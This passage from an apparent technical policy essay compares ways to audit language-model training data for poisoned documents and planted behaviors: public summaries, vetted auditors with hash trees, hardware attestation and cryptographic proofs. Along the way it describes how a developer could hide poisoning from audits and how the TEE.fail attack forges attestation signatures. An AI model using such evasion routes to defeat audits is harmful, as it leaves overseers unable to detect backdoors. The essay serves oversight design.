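The summary lets a newspaper find out whether a company collected its articles, and might reveal an odd source, such as a political party's website among the largest. It is close to useless for finding a planted behavior, because a list of websites doesn't show which pages a company used, and an attacker could put 250 poisoned documents on sites too small to appear. Companies report the total amount of text by choosing from broad ranges. One runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which includes both Open-1B's 450.5 billion and Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion.

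The summary also can't support a lineage check. It includes no hashes, so an outsider can't connect the description to particular files, or the files to the weights.

### Access for vetted auditors

A developer that cannot publish its data can still let selected auditors examine it. They would sign a confidentiality agreement, work on the developer's machines and search the whole corpus with their own software. The public would then have to trust the auditors' skill and independence, which is hard to guarantee when the developer picks and pays them.

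The auditors would need to know that they are looking at the real corpus, since a developer could remove the poisoned documents before the visit. If the developer published the root of a hash tree of all its documents before training started, the auditors could recalculate the root during their visit and see whether anything had changed.

The same tree allows partial publication. Outsiders pick documents at random, and the developer publishes those it has the right to share. Proving that one of 332.2 million documents belongs to the tree takes 29 hashes, less than a kilobyte. But a sample large enough to include one of 250 poisoned documents would need about 4 million documents, and a developer could claim legal reasons for withholding the poisoned ones.

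A root published in advance still doesn't show that the developer trained on that corpus and nothing else. To check this, the auditors have to replay some training steps during the visit, which requires exactly reproducible training. If training is also reproducible across different hardware, they can bring their own computer for the replay and don't have to trust the developer's.

### Attestation by secure hardware

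Secure hardware could support a lineage check without showing anybody the data. Some processors and recent NVIDIA GPUs can run a program in a protected mode that the machine's owner cannot look into or alter. Each chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign a statement about what it ran. For a stretch of training from step t−1 to step t, the statement would contain

signature of [hash(code), hash(b_t), hash(s_{t−1}), hash(s_t)]

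Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature. If the statements form an unbroken chain from the starting weights to the released ones, they show that the named code and data produced the model. Nobody has to repeat the run, so rounding differences between runs do not matter.

The weak point is physical access. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented TEE.fail, an attack that reads the memory traffic of Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing under $1,000. They used it to extract the signing keys and forge statements. Chipmakers generally don't design their protection to cover such attacks because they expect cloud companies to guard their buildings, but in an audit, the company under investigation may own the building.

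Cryptographic proofs need no such trust but still take far too much computation. Some researchers suggest proving only a random sample of steps. By Arun and colleagues' figure, proving takes at least 10,000 times the original computation, so proving 1.2% of a run would still take at least 120 times as much computation as the training.

The table compares the arrangements by what they ask outsiders to believe.

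| Arrangement | What it can show | What outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary | The main sources, described by the developer | The developer |
| Visit by vetted auditors | What a search of the full data finds | The auditors, and without a replay also the developer's claim that it used this data |
| Attested training | That data with a published hash produced the weights | The chipmaker, and that nobody tampered with the machines |
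| Published data with a complete exact replay | That the published data produced the weights | The replay software, and at least one honest auditor for each stretch |

Attestation doesn't show whether the data is poisoned, so a developer who uses it would also have to let auditors search the files. Every arrangement except the summary has to be set up before training starts.
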